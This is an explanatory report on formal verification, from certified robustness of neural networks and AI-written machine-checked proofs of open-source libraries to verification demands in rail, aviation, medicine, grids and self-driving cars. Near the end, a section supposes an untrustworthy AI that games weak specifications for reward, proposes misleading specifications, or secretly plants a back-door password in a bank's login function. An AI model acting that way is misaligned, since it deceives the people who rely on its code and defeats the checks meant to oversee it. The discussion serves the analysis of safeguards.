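Researchers usually measure certified robustness on standard datasets of small images. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that a verifier proves it would still label correctly after any change up to a given size. A limit of 2/255, for example, lets each colour value move by up to 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares the main training methods. The table gives the highest certified accuracy reported there or by Ladner and colleagues, with the same network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The last column shows a network that Melis and colleagues trained to resist attacks, without trying to make that resistance provable.

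| Test and allowed change | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy without certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 of the full range | 94.0% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), 2/255 | 66.0% | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.4% | 54.8% | 73.6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object), 1/255 | 28.4% | 41.9% | 46.8% |

The full loss is larger than the last column shows, because making a network resist attacks also lowers its accuracy. Ordinary networks pre-trained on large collections of other pictures have exceeded 99% on CIFAR-10 since 2020. The loss is a very high assurance overhead for protection against changes that a person would barely notice.

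A developer also cannot train a network normally and verify it afterwards. The attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network in the 2/255 row withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72% of pictures, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. Certified training therefore penalises loose interval bounds to make the finished network easier to analyse. Melis and colleagues got the best results among ReLU networks in their comparison by combining this penalty with training the network to imitate the attack-resistant one.

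Larger networks can be harder to verify. In tests that Kaulen ran for the competition, widening a CIFAR-10 network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered its certified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images for the wide network, compared with 7% for the narrow one. The wide network may still be the more robust of the two, but finding out would require a faster verifier.

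### Guarantees for bigger networks

One way around this is to choose an architecture whose bounds stay tight. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. If such a network scores a picture 0.6 above the line dividing "cat" from "not cat", no change to the picture smaller than 0.6 can flip the answer. Certifying this takes almost no extra computation.

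Most earlier networks of this type had 32 million parameters or fewer, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion parameters, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet is up to 8 points higher than that of earlier designs. Size alone therefore no longer prevents developers from proving this one property, provided they build the network for it. But Hu and colleagues had to leave out attention, the central mechanism of language models, because they had no simple way to limit how much it can magnify a change in its input.

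Randomized smoothing works with almost any network because it doesn't look inside. The program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each, and returns the majority answer. If the top answer has probability p under noise of strength σ, then no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The intuition is that two nearby pictures look much alike under heavy noise, so the vote can't differ much between them.

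The program has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote rather than to the network's answer on a single picture. A certificate typically takes thousands of runs. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet for a method of this kind, and 32.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5. The radius measures the total change to the picture. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, each value changes by about 1/255.

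### Proofs based on understanding the network

The methods so far prove robustness around one input at a time. A proof about a network's behaviour on all inputs would be far more useful. To get one, researchers have first tried to work out how the network does its task through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 single-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models attend much more to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy with far less computation than trying all 16.8 million possible inputs.

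| Proof | Operations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its parts and check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how it weighs and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on how attention averages its inputs, which means that if the model is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. This cut the computation by a factor of about four million and lost less than five points. The third proof cut the computation by only another factor of 16 and lost 25 points.

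The losses come from whatever the explanation leaves out. A proof has to cover the worst way the omitted parts could combine, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case total was large enough to make the bound useless. Interval bounds have the same problem as networks get deeper, but here it appeared in a model with only one layer.

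People also had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a program could in principle construct the proof from a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe a network's activity as a combination of simpler features. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron instead proved automatically that certain prompts fix a transformer's output whatever text follows, up to a given length (*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, 2025). The guarantee covers a huge number of inputs, but they too tested their method on a single-layer model.

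### How hard is exact verification?

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is in the worst case as hard as many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has a form like "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can compute max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 when that condition fails and 0 when it holds. With one neuron for each condition, the outputs add up to zero only if the puzzle is solved. Extra neurons rule out fractional inputs such as 0.5. A verifier that could always determine whether the total can reach zero could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle. VNN-COMP uses networks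 of this sort to catch faulty verifiers, since the organisers know the right answers in advance.

Even simple networks are hard to verify. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs gaps in the original NP-completeness proofs and shows that the result holds even for networks with one layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that reachability remains NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide. The problem can be harder still for networks with rounded, finite-precision numbers, which are what computers run, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023).

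Until October 2026, most computer scientists also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI then refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Arguments that relied on this hypothesis to show that network verification must take exponential time have lost their support. The NP-completeness result did not rely on it and still stands.

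The refutation doesn't provide a practical verifier either. A method that takes less than exponential time can still be far too slow. One that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2^50,000 of them for a million variables. Translating a large network into 3-SAT could also add enough variables to cancel out the gain. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and α,β-CROWN routinely settles problems that would take far too long if it had to try every combination of neuron states.

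### What would the proof have to say?

Even a verifier that could check any exactly stated property of a trillion-parameter model in a second could not prove a chatbot safe, because nobody can yet write down which answers are unsafe. Engineers can write down which advice from a collision-avoidance network is wrong in which situations, because the network takes in five numbers and chooses among five pieces of advice.

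The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to trying. Its sentences include people asking a chatbot whether it is human and people asking for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence and each of its rewordings into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks that a small classifier gives the same result everywhere in the box that encloses those lists. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

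*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a full-sized language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Plain sampling gives an upper bound, just as failure-free trials of a world model do. The paper's own method searches for harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them, which gives a lower bound with no statistical uncertainty. The lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe on that prompt, but not that it is safe.

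They also concede that listing all the harmful answers isn't feasible, so instead of a specification they use an "oracle", which may be a list of banned words, another neural network or a human moderator. The bound is exact for what the oracle would flag, but how well that matches actual harm depends on the oracle. A faster verifier would let them cover more answers and prompts, but it would not improve the oracle.

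An ordinary filter can check each of a chatbot's answers for some easily specified properties, such as containing no password from a given list or being valid code, without a proof about the network. Direct proofs offer more when a property compares the network's behaviour on different inputs, because a filter that checks one answer at a time can't establish, for example, that changing only an applicant's name never changes a loan decision.

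## Machine-checked software written by frontier models

Ordinary software is much easier to reason about than a neural network. Each instruction has an exact meaning, and programmers divide their code into parts with separate jobs, so a proof can deal with one part at a time. But for decades hardly anyone wrote such proofs, because they took an enormous amount of skilled work.

### Half a working day for every line

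The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices). In 2009 its developers finished a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code does what an abstract specification requires. The code had 8,700 lines, the proof had 200,000, and the work took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of C. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed less proof for its size. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

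In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, expert attackers made sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter, that used the seL4 kernel and other verified components. Those components withstood the attacks. But verifying a million-line program at seL4's rate would take about 2,300 person-years.

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI was about to change this. He thought proofs suit language models unusually well because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model invents, and the model tries again. He also expected AI to increase the demand for proofs, since he would much rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. Around the same time, an engineer at the verification company Galois wrote in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code was surprisingly good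 at this work. It could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".

### ARIA's bet on the gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had a more ambitious aim than cheaper proofs. Its programme, described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), aimed to show that a gatekeeper could safeguard many valuable uses of frontier AI. General models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would search for the proofs. Developers would then fine-tune a general model into a controller that was easy to verify. Each of the programme's three technical areas faced an objection.

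| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | Training AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A learned controller, in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and outperforms uncertified ones |
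| Applications | The economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that uses such a system in production |

The last two objections are close to this forecast's question, so the programme directly tested outcome (a), in which the leading general systems are themselves assurance-oriented.

Dalrymple expected verified systems to earn less than unrestricted ones. The plan included a simple game-theoretic model in which the main players in AI decided whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In this model, cooperation could become rational if the verified route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. In Dalrymple's sketch of a successful programme, that share was about 20%. No company would willingly give up four fifths of its potential profit while its rivals gave up nothing, so the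 plan needed an agreement as well as a working gatekeeper.

In November 2025 ARIA was about to choose a team for the machine-learning area when it cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because general models would probably gain many of the necessary abilities "soon by default". Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

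ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning into the programme's software tools, because waiting for the next general model looked better than training a specialised one. This decision was in line with the bitter lesson, but it rested on a forecast, since nobody built the specialised system to compare. The forecast has held up well for writing proofs. There is much less evidence that it holds for building models of power grids and epidemics, the other skill the programme wanted.

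The gatekeeper is also no longer central to the programme. Nora Ammann, who now directs it, writes in its new thesis from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". ARIA therefore shifted its aim from persuading the world to adopt gatekeepers to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann worries that AI can write software far faster than anyone can check it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which might have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

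The programme runs until the end of 2027 and still aims to certify some controllers with a monitor and a backup. But its main product is now a set of open-source tools that fleets of general AI agents can use to produce verified software and designs. That is much closer to outcome (b), in which verifiers check part of what end-to-end models produce. The change carries some weight as evidence because the people who made it had wanted outcome (a).

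### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Five months after the new thesis, Anthropic and Theorem, a start-up that develops AI for program verification, showed how far general models had come. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. That is roughly 900 times the length of seL4's proofs.

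The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library a stream of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzz tests can find bugs, but they cannot prove that none are left.

However, a fuzz test already contains most of a specification, because it fixes which function to call, how to pass the input and what counts as a failure. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the conversion into a formal statement was automatic. In plain words, the statement is:

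For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally.

Exiting normally excludes crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks in the code for conditions that should always hold). There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, so a proof has to cover all of them at once. Claude wrote these proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant that works much like Lean.

An attempted proof can expose a bug. Suppose, for example, that the first four bytes of a file hold a number n, which should be the length of the content that follows. The program knows the file's true size, which is at least 4 bytes.

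```
uint32_t n = read_length(data);   // the length the file claims
if (n + 4 <= size)                // is the file long enough?
    process(data + 4, n);         // read the next n bytes
```

The check has a subtle bug. Because n is a 32-bit number, sums that reach 2³² wrap around to zero. If the file gives n as 4,294,967,295, then n + 4 becomes 3, so the check passes and the program reads far beyond the end of the file.

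To prove that this can't happen, Claude would have to show that n + 4 is at most the file's size in ordinary arithmetic. The program ensures this only for the wrapped sum. The two sums are equal except when n has one of its four highest values, so the proof fails for exactly those values. Changing the check to *n <= size - 4* fixes the problem, and the proof succeeds. A purely random fuzz test would hit one of the four values about once in a billion attempts. Real fuzz tests try extreme values on purpose and might well find this bug, but they can easily miss a bug that needs several unusual conditions at once.

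A stuck proof doesn't always mean that the code is wrong, since the prover may have overlooked a useful fact. But according to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files.

It is less clear how much of this success came from the proofs. Claude might have found many of the same bugs just by reading the code, and a fair comparison would give it the same amount of computation without Rocq. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* offers some evidence that proofs help. The company verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a high effort setting. But Category Labs chose those examples to make this point, so they don't show how often verification finds bugs that the model misses.

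### Why the proofs are so long

Claude wrote about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. This ratio is not directly comparable to seL4's because the two projects counted and proved different things.

| | seL4 | One of Claude's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 18,000 RISC-V instructions |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 600,000 lines of Rocq |
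| Ratio | 23 lines of proof per line of C | 33 lines of proof per instruction |
| Property | The kernel behaves as its specification requires | The program exits normally on inputs under 64 MB |

One line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, which makes Claude's ratio look better than it would per line of C. The compiled program probably also contains parts of the standard C library, which don't belong to the tested library. seL4's property is far stronger than Claude's, which would hold even for a program that ignored its input and stopped immediately.

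Length also meant more when people wrote the proofs. The seL4 team had good reason to keep its proof short, because people had to write and maintain it. A model can easily repeat the same argument a thousand times. The reported counts also vary. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, credits Claude with a billion lines for the same project. A comparison of human labour would be more useful, and Theorem gives one for an earlier project. AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on program proofs from Rocq to Lean and proved the translations correct. People spent about two working days on it, and the company estimates that they would have needed 2.75 years without AI. That is a speed-up of about 350 times, although a textbook is far tidier than a production library.

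### What the no-crash proofs leave out

The guarantee covers 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An entry point is the place where a fuzz test calls into a library, so code that no fuzz test reaches has no proof. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and Linux. They don't cover errors that arise when several threads run at once, problems with libraries that a program loads while it is running, or hardware faults.

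A proof about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it covers only that compiled version. If a library is proved correct for RISC-V, an open processor design that is fairly easy to describe mathematically, the x86 version still needs its own proof. Most servers and many laptops have x86 processors.

This limit may not last long. Eight days after Anthropic's study, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof covering everything a complete x86 program does as a Linux process, from start to finish. Leip's team believes this is the first published proof of its kind. Frontier models did part of the work under expert guidance. The team wants a method that others can reuse for many programs, but one finished program is still far short of 123 libraries.

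A more basic limit is that software can do the wrong thing without crashing. A shop's website might let customers apply the same discount twice without any memory error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines such logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work. They rarely produce the signals that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Proving that software has no such bugs would first require someone to state the implicit rules explicitly.

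In two further cases, Anthropic and Theorem did prove that software gives the right results. Claude showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote a new interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it obeys a formal description of how Python behaves. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850. According to OpenNET, these were known edge cases, but the proof alone would not have revealed them.

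### From single functions to whole systems

Researchers had been measuring progress on smaller tasks since 2024, many of them in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the specification next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets it. The solver often needs hints. This example adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
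  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The *ensures* line is the specification. The two *invariant* lines are hints for the solver, which checks that both are true when the loop starts and that each pass keeps them true. When the loop ends, i equals n, and the specification follows.

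DafnyBench, which Chloe Loughridge and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a model can restore the verification hints removed from 782 programs. The best model at the time succeeded on 68% of them. By September 2025 the best result was 96%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

A harder task is to write both the code and the proof from a specification alone, which researchers call vericoding. In a large test from the same month, models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, but part of the gap probably comes from the tools. Dafny's solver fills in most of a proof automatically, while in Lean the model has to write more of the steps.

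VeruSAGE-Bench, from December 2025, is closer to real engineering because its 849 unfinished proofs come from eight verified Rust systems. The best combination of model and agent software completed more than 80% of them. All these figures are old by now, and whole projects are more informative. In *Formalizing CPython*, David Andrews and Chao Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython functions in Lean and prove facts about them. By November it had finished 4,071 functions, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas, but this was only 16% of CPython.

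The companies that built AI provers for mathematics are also entering the field. Keles notes that Harmonic now verifies C programs and hardware designs. Its prover, Aristotle, has also worked on cryptographic code for Ethereum. Tools translated the production code from Rust into Lean, human specialists formally defined what it should compute, and Aristotle and a second AI prover wrote the proofs.

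### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Many specialists think that the hard part of verification has moved from the proof to the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026) respond to an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Using a couple of short prompts, Cherny had Opus 5.5 formalize the code of the company's agent software and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct, because a proof covers only the model's own description of the code and the properties it chose to check. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in experts remaining necessary. Ammann, who doesn't have that interest, also writes that trust increasingly rests on the specifications and their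 assumptions.

A specification can be incomplete. For example, if a sorting program is required only to produce output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is well known, but the specification for a payroll system can go wrong in many less familiar ways.

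Sometimes no specification exists. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Andrews and Zhang therefore had the model translate each function into Lean line by line, then test the translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A separate agent had to approve each translation. Stating exactly what happens in odd cases, such as when an object alters a dictionary in the middle of a search, led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

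These proofs also have assumptions that a user could overlook. One of the copied functions calculates how many numbers are in a range, such as every third number from 10 to 50. Every proof about it assumes that the step (three in this example) is not zero. That assumption is reasonable, but the proofs apply to a program only if something else ensures that the step is never zero.

Misunderstandings about what verification covers have already caused trouble. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to formally verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, later had to explain how the system could contain a bug after such an announcement. The verification had established strong properties, but only for parts of the system. Keles, who is optimistic about verification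 overall, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and says the label alone gives him little confidence in a system.

A good reply to the bottleneck claim is that people often don't have to write the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads a program in Rocq and automatically produces the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. Theorem argues that much software development is like this, because as a codebase grows, many new features rearrange old ones and must preserve what the old ones did. The projects above obtained their specifications in several ways.

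| Source of the specification | What a proof can establish | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An existing fuzz test | The program doesn't crash | Its results |
| A published standard | The program follows the standard | Anything the standard omits, or a mistake in formalizing it |
| An older program | The new program does the same | Bugs that both share |
| A new formal description of existing behaviour | The program fits the description | Cases where the description and the real behaviour differ |

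The claim is therefore too general. Anthropic and Theorem needed very little new specification to rule out crashes in 123 libraries, and crashes and memory errors cause many of the worst security holes. Optimising, translating and tidying existing code should also be fairly easy to specify. The bottleneck is real for new behaviour, where no older program or standard exists, and for software whose purpose depends on people, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Better provers won't help much there, and ARIA is funding work on finding out what the people affected want.

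This evidence favours outcome (b) in software but doesn't settle it. Anthropic's study shows that a leading developer can verify a great deal of code, but it was a research project on other people's libraries, not a service that routinely checks what customers' models write. The no-crash property might not qualify, because outcome (b) requires a specification of what the output should do. The zlib proof is a better example of what would count.

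### What a verified program reveals about its author

As in mathematics, if the checker is sound, nobody has to trust a verified program's author on anything the specification covers. A funding call that sotaletters published in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* lists proof checkers themselves as possible targets for verification.

But a hostile model can write a valid proof as well as an honest one can, so the proof is evidence of the model's ability and hardly any evidence of how it will behave when nobody checks its work or when a task has no formal specification. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models with ARIA's tools, but the reward would also depend on the specification, and a model could learn to look for weak specifications.

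Ammann's programme assumes that AI agents can do most of the work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, a question she lists as unresolved. An untrustworthy agent could waste effort, propose misleading specifications or leave out an inconvenient assumption. A second agent can review the specification, as in the CPython project, but two copies of the same model may miss the same problems.

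Suppose an AI writes the function that checks passwords for a bank and secretly makes it accept one extra password. A proof that the function never crashes would still succeed. A full specification, which requires the function to accept the customer's password and reject everything else, would rule out the back door even if nobody suspected one. The function could still leak the real password through tiny differences in how long it takes to answer, unless the specification also covers timing.

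## High-stakes fields: where verification is required and what it costs

Few banks would ask for such a proof, but RATP, which operates the Paris metro, has asked for similar ones for decades. Its driverless Line 14, which opened in 1998, uses safety software that engineers developed with the B method. They start with a short mathematical model of what the software must do, refine it in steps until a program can translate it into ordinary code, and prove at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one.

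### A train that can't leave with its doors open

A toy model in the style of B has one safety rule, the invariant, and two operations:

```
INVARIANT   doors = open  =>  speed = 0

open_doors  =  PRE speed = 0       THEN doors := open       END
speed_up    =  PRE doors = closed  THEN speed := speed + 1  END
```

As with the loop in Dafny, a prover has to show that each operation keeps the rule true. If the engineer forgot the condition on *speed_up*, a train with its doors open could start moving at speed 1. That would break the rule, so the proof would fail and the engineer would see why.

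Line 14's safety software had 86,000 lines of code and 27,800 statements to prove. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method used for the project, reported that software proved about 92% of the statements automatically and that people spent about seven person-months on the rest. The seL4 kernel took 20 person-years for a tenth as much code. This comparison overstates B's advantage because the seven months exclude the work of writing the models. Train control also uses much simpler logic than an operating system, and its engineers wrote the software with proof in mind from the start.

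The European standard for rail software "highly recommends" formal methods at its two strictest safety levels but also accepts other combinations of techniques, so the demand for proof came more from the customer than from the law. Developers generally keep learned components out of this layer, but those building driverless trains do use them to spot obstacles, where a false alarm only stops the train.

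Railways suit verification unusually well. A train can only move along its track, so the world model is simple, and stopping is nearly always a safe fallback. But the model gets the train's speed from a sensor. If the wheels slide on wet rails and the sensor reads zero, the doors may open while the train is moving, even though the proof still holds.

### Aircraft: no networks at the top two levels

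The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, doesn't require proof, despite the field's reputation for strictness. It grades software from A to E, with level A for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Developers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements, and test until they have exercised the whole program. A supplement lets them replace some of the tests with proofs. In 2003, an automatic analyser proved that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, 132,000 lines of C, would never divide by zero or make similar errors.

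Neural networks don't fit this process. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) adds that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage and show almost nothing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants evidence about the training as well as the finished software. Its March 2024 guidance asks developers to quantify how much worse a network might perform on new data, test it in adverse conditions, and monitor whether its inputs stay within the range for which its performance is guaranteed. If doubts remain, they have to add a separate layer of protection. Even then, EASA said it would initially refuse learned components at levels A and B because it had too little experience with them.

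The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead works case by case. Collins Aerospace deliberately brought it an easy case, a small neural network that suggests a good cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, the pilot makes the decision, and the function is only level D. The aim was to agree on what evidence would be enough, and the two sides did.

An international standard for learned components, ED-324, will cover only levels C and D at first. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its drafters, who include regulators, have not agreed on how to handle levels A and B. They expected publication in mid-2026, but EUROCAE, one of the two bodies writing it, lists a target of December 31, 2026.

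Binding European rules are also unfinished. Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026, and the agency had not responded to them as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Hybrid systems have no early regulatory advantage, because the proposal covers learned models and leaves hybrids for later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*), and EASA extended its draft guidance to symbolic AI only in June (EASA, 2026).

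A less prominent principle may matter more. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, proposes that a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer could then use a frontier model to write flight-control code, provided that approved methods verified the code, even though the model itself would have no chance of being approved to fly the aircraft. This is outcome (b), with the output checked to aviation standards.

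The design of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X falls between hand-written and learned. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move, instead of rules for when a pilot should climb or descend. A computer then worked out the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. Most of the safety evidence comes from simulated encounters and flight tests. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues proved under what conditions advice keeps two aircraft apart, then found cases where the system's table gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. For the drone version, ACAS Xu, researchers compressed a table of about two gigabytes into neural networks roughly a thousand times smaller. Verifiers use these networks as a benchmark, but the official standard still uses tables.

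### Medicine and the power grid

High stakes alone don't create a demand for proof. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Manufacturers support them with performance data, often comparing them with a device already on the market. Nobody can write a formal specification of what a tumour looks like, so there is little to prove. Drug pumps and pacemakers are easier to specify, and academics have verified models of both, but the FDA asks pump makers for a structured safety argument rather than a machine-checked proof. Learned components have therefore spread furthest in the tasks that are hardest to specify, usually with a doctor checking their output.

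Electricity grids already have something close to a gatekeeper. North American operators must assess at least every 30 minutes whether the grid is within its limits and would stay there after a failure, such as the loss of a major line. They use a physical model of the network to check a list of possible failures. This isn't a proof, but it doesn't depend on where a proposed setting came from, so settings suggested by a learned controller could go through the same check. Learned models already forecast demand and wind power. Nuclear regulators have gone further. For Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, engineers used mathematical analysis to compare the code of the main protection system with its specification.

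### Three ways to drive a car

Self-driving is a harder test, because companies with different designs compete on public streets and lose customers if their cars crash or drive too cautiously. In the traditional modular design, one part identifies the objects around the car, another predicts what they will do, and a third plans a path. An end-to-end design turns camera images directly into steering and braking.

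Tesla has moved furthest towards the end-to-end design. In early 2024 it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written driving code with neural networks, and its cars rely on cameras alone.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, started with a modular system and has moved a long way in the same direction. It said in late 2025 that a large learned model now underlies the whole system and that training signals flow through it from end to end. But the model still explicitly identifies objects and road features as an intermediate step, and a separate onboard layer checks the paths it generates. Waymo has also kept its laser scanners, radar and detailed maps.

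Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, uses learned networks too, but puts formal rules around the car's decisions. It published these rules in 2017 as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it might still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The formula takes the distance the rear car covers in the worst case and subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

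Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8. The safe distance is then about 40 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. The more cautious braking assumption therefore nearly doubles the gap, and in city traffic other drivers will pull into it.

A car that follows the rule can't run into the car in front, as long as that car behaves within the assumed limits and the sensors see it. The sensors are the weak point, so Mobileye builds two separate perception systems, one with cameras and the other with radar and laser scanners. If each failed once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But heavy rain can affect both at once, so they could fail together much more often than that.

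### What the crash figures count

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. That implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

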